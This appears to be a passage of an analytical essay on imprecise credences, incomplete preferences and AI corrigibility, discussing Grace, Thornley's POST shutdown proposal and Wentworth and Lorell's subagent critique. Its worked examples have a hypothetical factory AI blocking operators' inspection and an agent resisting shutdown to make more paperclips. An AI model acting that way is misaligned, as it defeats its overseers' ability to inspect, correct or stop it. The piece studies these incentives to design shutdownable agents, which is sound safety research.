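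Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but argues that a forecast only needs coherence to make some behaviour more likely. She adds that behaviour an observer could interpret as coherent may still conflict with the motives behind it. Suppose an assistant agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount that limits the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. If the assistant really wants a good membership and a low price, but weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change. Its developers also have a reason to change it, because otherwise a competitor's more consistent assistant may replace it.

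Grace expects such changes to remove waste while leaving a system's goals roughly the same. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different aims achieves less than it would under any one of them, and a system that stops working against itself should likewise pursue its goals more effectively. Few systems would instead come to want a particular series of twitches. But she doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years, and the arguments may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences. AI Impacts also concludes that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*

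This seems the most useful of the three positions for forecasting, but it supports precision less strongly than goal-directedness. Grace gives the example of a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball. She expects it to settle on a single rate of about twelve. But if the creature remembers its earlier trades, it can keep its range and still avoid buying a red ball for fourteen blue balls and selling one for eleven. It then wastes nothing, so the pressure she describes does not push it toward a single rate.

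### Exact goals and imprecise beliefs

Suppose an AI system runs a factory and its only goal is to make as many machine parts as possible. Its operators ask to inspect the factory. If the system allows the inspection, it will make 100 parts if the operators keep the factory open and none if they close it. If it blocks the inspection, it will make 40 parts for certain from the materials it has.

A system with a precise credence in closure will allow the inspection if that credence is below 0.6 and block it if it is above. If the credence instead ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, allowing the inspection is worth between 20 and 80 parts. Maximality then permits either choice, because allowing has the higher expected value under some functions in the credal set and blocking has the higher expected value under others. The worst-case rule requires the system to block the inspection, because blocking is worth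 40 parts and allowing may be worth only 20.

To predict what a system that follows maximality will do, we also need to know how it chooses among permitted options. It might do whatever it did last time, or defer to its operators whenever maximality permits. A rule of deferring would be fairly robust to changes in payoffs. If blocking came to yield 45 parts instead of 40, a system with a precise credence of 0.58 would switch from allowing the inspection to blocking it, while the system with the range would still have no preference and so would defer.

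A series of choices complicates this. Suppose the system can't block anyone until it has traded five parts from its stock for a lock. If it ignores its past choices, it may get the lock and then let the inspectors in anyway, losing five parts for nothing. Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down prevents this waste. But once the system has the lock, the policy rules out letting the inspectors in, because the system has already turned down the better option of letting them in and keeping the parts. Unless it learns something new, it has to block them. So the policy that protects an imprecise agent from losses can also commit it to resisting because of a precaution it took earlier.

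In other circumstances, the worst-case rule does make a system cautious. Suppose the operators promise to let the factory make 40 parts if the system cooperates. If the system blocks the inspection, the factory will make 100 parts, or none if the operators break in. The system's credence that they would break in ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, so the expected output from blocking ranges from 20 to 80 parts. The rule compares the lowest of these, 20, with the 40 parts from cooperating, so the system cooperates.

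| | Value of allowing | Value of blocking | Maximality | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators might close the factory | 20 to 80 | 40 | Permits either | Requires blocking |
| Operators might break in | 40 | 20 to 80 | Permits either | Requires allowing |

The worst-case rule favours whichever option guarantees more, which can mean taking drastic steps. If the system in the first case couldn't rule out that closure was certain, its probability range for closure would extend to 1, and allowing the inspection might be worth nothing. It would then block the inspection even if doing so guaranteed only one part. Infra-Bayesian agents choose by the worst case, so whether they would resist interference depends heavily on which possibilities their credal sets include.

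### Gaps that learning can close

The factory system has no preference under maximality because it doesn't know what its operators will do. If new evidence narrowed its credence in closure to between 0.7 and 0.8, allowing the inspection would be worth only 20 to 30 parts, and blocking it would be worth more under every function. A rule of deferring when maximality permits would no longer help, because maximality would not permit allowing the inspection. Anyone who relied on the system's uncertainty to keep it cooperative would lose that protection when the system learned that its operators probably meant to stop it.

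Other gaps come from values. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield discuss agents who consider two goods incommensurate in value. They observe that incomplete preferences are common in ordinary life, and argue for revising decision theory to advise people who have them. Someone could know exactly how a career in law and a career in music would turn out and still not rank one above the other. More information about the careers wouldn't help, though reflection might change what the person valued.

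We can tell the two kinds apart by asking whether the agent would still lack a preference if it knew the outcome of every option. The factory system would then prefer the option that produced more parts. Retraining could close a gap in an AI system's values, but learning more facts about the world wouldn't.

### Thornley's shutdown proposal

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes using gaps in an agent's preferences to stop it from resisting shutdown. He starts from two theorems showing that, under conditions that look mild, an agent will rarely be neutral about when people shut it down. These theorems assume complete preferences. If an agent with complete preferences ranks a short life and a long life equally, even a slight improvement to the long one gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and a slight improvement to the short one gives it a reason to seek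 shutdown.

Thornley would therefore train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he calls POST. A trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life up to shutdown. A POST-agent that likes paperclips will prefer a two-step life in which it makes five paperclips to one in which it makes four. But it has no preference between either of these lives and any three-step life, however many paperclips it makes in the longer life.

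Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. Developers can then train this lack of preference directly. They give the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier choices so that it can't simply alternate. Thornley and his co-authors found the method worked well on simple reinforcement-learning agents.

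An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would obviously not be safe. Thornley's argument that a POST-agent wouldn't do this has four steps:

1. Outside training, the agent chooses between gambles. A competent agent will give every possible length of life some probability whatever it does. If it ever gave a length zero probability, no evidence could change its mind, and it might bet everything it had against that length for no possible gain.
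2. An agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes won't pay to make one of them more likely. If you don't prefer any flavour of ice cream on a prize wheel to any other, you won't bribe the server to bias the spin.
3. A POST-agent lacks a preference between lives of different lengths, and Thornley shows that under some further conditions this extends to gambles. So it won't pay to shift probability from one length to another. He calls this Neutrality.
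4. Resisting shutdown usually costs something. If the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one, it won't resist in those cases.

Thornley expects ordinary training to teach agents the second step, because an agent that paid a barista to hand it one of two identical cups of coffee rather than the other would be wasting its user's money.

He illustrates the result with an agent that can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown:

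| | Chance of surviving to make two more paperclips | Total if it doesn't survive | Total if it does | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 90% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected number of paperclips will resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of life. For both lengths, allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip, so the neutral agent always allows it.

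Reasoning like this can go wrong when a choice affects which case occurs. In an example of Joyce's, a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. Whether you return to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you would rather not have paid, but you should pay because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley answers that you prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to saving $10 and having a smashed one. A POST-agent doesn't similarly prefer resisting shutdown and living longer to allowing it and living a shorter life, even though the longer life contains more paperclips.

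The proposal doesn't require imprecise credences. The gambles have exact probabilities, and Thornley cites Dutch-book and accuracy arguments as reasons to expect competent agents to update by conditioning on their evidence. Imprecision about the time of shutdown wouldn't affect the choice in the paperclip example, because allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip whatever the chance of survival. But an agent that also had imprecise credences about how many paperclips it would make in a life of a given length might also lack a preference between lives of the same length, in which case Neutrality wouldn't determine its choice.

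Neutrality concerns only shutdown, and even there it doesn't determine what an agent will do when it can resist without giving anything up. Researchers use the term corrigibility for a broader property that includes accepting modification and repairing safety measures. If the factory's operators wanted to remove half its machines without switching the system off, a neutral system could still have a reason to stop them, because keeping the machines would let it make more parts in the same time before shutdown.

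### Would capable agents fill the gaps?

The AI researcher John Wentworth once argued that an agent with incomplete preferences need not do anything self-defeating, but he later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and Lorell argue that such an agent can do better by its own standards if it commits itself to more complete preferences, and that this threatens Thornley's plan.

They model the agent as two subagents that must both approve any trade. The subagents value pizzas as follows:

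| Pizza | First subagent | Second subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both subagents prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Suppose the agent has mushroom half the time and can trade it for anchovy, and has anchovy the other half and can trade it for pepperoni. A different subagent vetoes each trade, so the agent keeps whatever it has. If both drop their vetoes, the agent still gets anchovy half the time, but it gets pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half. The first subagent's average rises from 1.5 to 2, and the second's from 2 to 2.5.

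If one offer is more common than the other, the subagents can drop each veto with a suitable probability, so that the agent gets anchovy as often as before. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a deal is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare either with a third. They conclude that agents with such gaps in their preferences have an incentive to fill them.

The deal threatens Thornley's plan. If mushroom and pepperoni stand for two short lives and anchovy for a long one, an agent that made the deal would always choose the long life over the worse short one, and might resist shutdown to get it.

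Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents judge each offer on its own. An agent that makes plans and keeps to them, which is Thornley's answer to money pumps, could decide in advance to accept both trades, because both subagents expect to gain. It would get the benefit without acquiring preferences about choices the plan doesn't cover. But in the situations it foresees, the planner acts much as it would if it had made the deal, so this reply limits their conclusion more than it refutes it.

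An agent that can't foresee its offers won't notice what it is missing, so it has no incentive to change. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or a training process could fill the gaps instead. This is a reasonable prediction if developers reward performance alone. But Thornley wants developers to train the gaps in on purpose, and developers could accept some loss of performance to get an agent that allows shutdown.

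More complete preferences also needn't make an agent resist shutdown. Thornley says that POST-agents' preferences are complete once people deploy them, because every choice they then face is between gambles that include the same lengths of life. Under his final version of Neutrality, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the probability of each length, so it won't give anything up to live longer.

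The deal faces a separate problem when the gaps come from beliefs. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents agree about which offers are likely. Suppose instead that the first subagent thinks the agent will start with mushroom 80 percent of the time, while the second thinks it will start with anchovy 80 percent of the time. Each expects to lose 0.4 on average if they drop both vetoes, and no other pair of probabilities makes both expect to gain. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance between the subagents might save the deal. That could work for two people with separate money, but the functions in a credal set describe the beliefs of one agent with one stock of money, so a bet between them would transfer nothing.

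### Which forecasts need precise credences

Forecasts require the system to have precise credences if they depend on the exact point at which it would change its behaviour. One example is the prediction that the factory system would block the inspection for 45 parts but not for 40. Another is the claim that outsiders could predict what a system will do from its goals and evidence alone. If the system has imprecise credences and follows maximality, outsiders would also have to know how it chooses among permitted options. They couldn't safely use its bets on one question to predict its behaviour on a related one, because it might use different functions in its credal set to make the two choices.

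Most well-known forecasts about dangerous goals assume only that a system coherently pursues some outcome. Thornley cites Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell for the hypothesis that many different goals give an agent a reason to resist shutdown. An agent with imprecise credences has the same reason whenever resisting is better under every function in its credal set. If blocking the inspection guaranteed the factory system 90 parts, the system would prefer to block it, because allowing the inspection is worth at most 80. Likewise, if more computing power would help a system whatever turned out to be true, the system would want more under both maximality and the worst-case rule. Imprecision changes the forecast mainly when the benefits of resisting shutdown or acquiring resources depend on something the system is very unsure about.

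Some harms require neither precise credences nor a stable goal. Even a model with incoherent probabilities and no particular goal could help a criminal because it follows instructions, or flatter users into bad decisions because its training rewarded answers they liked.
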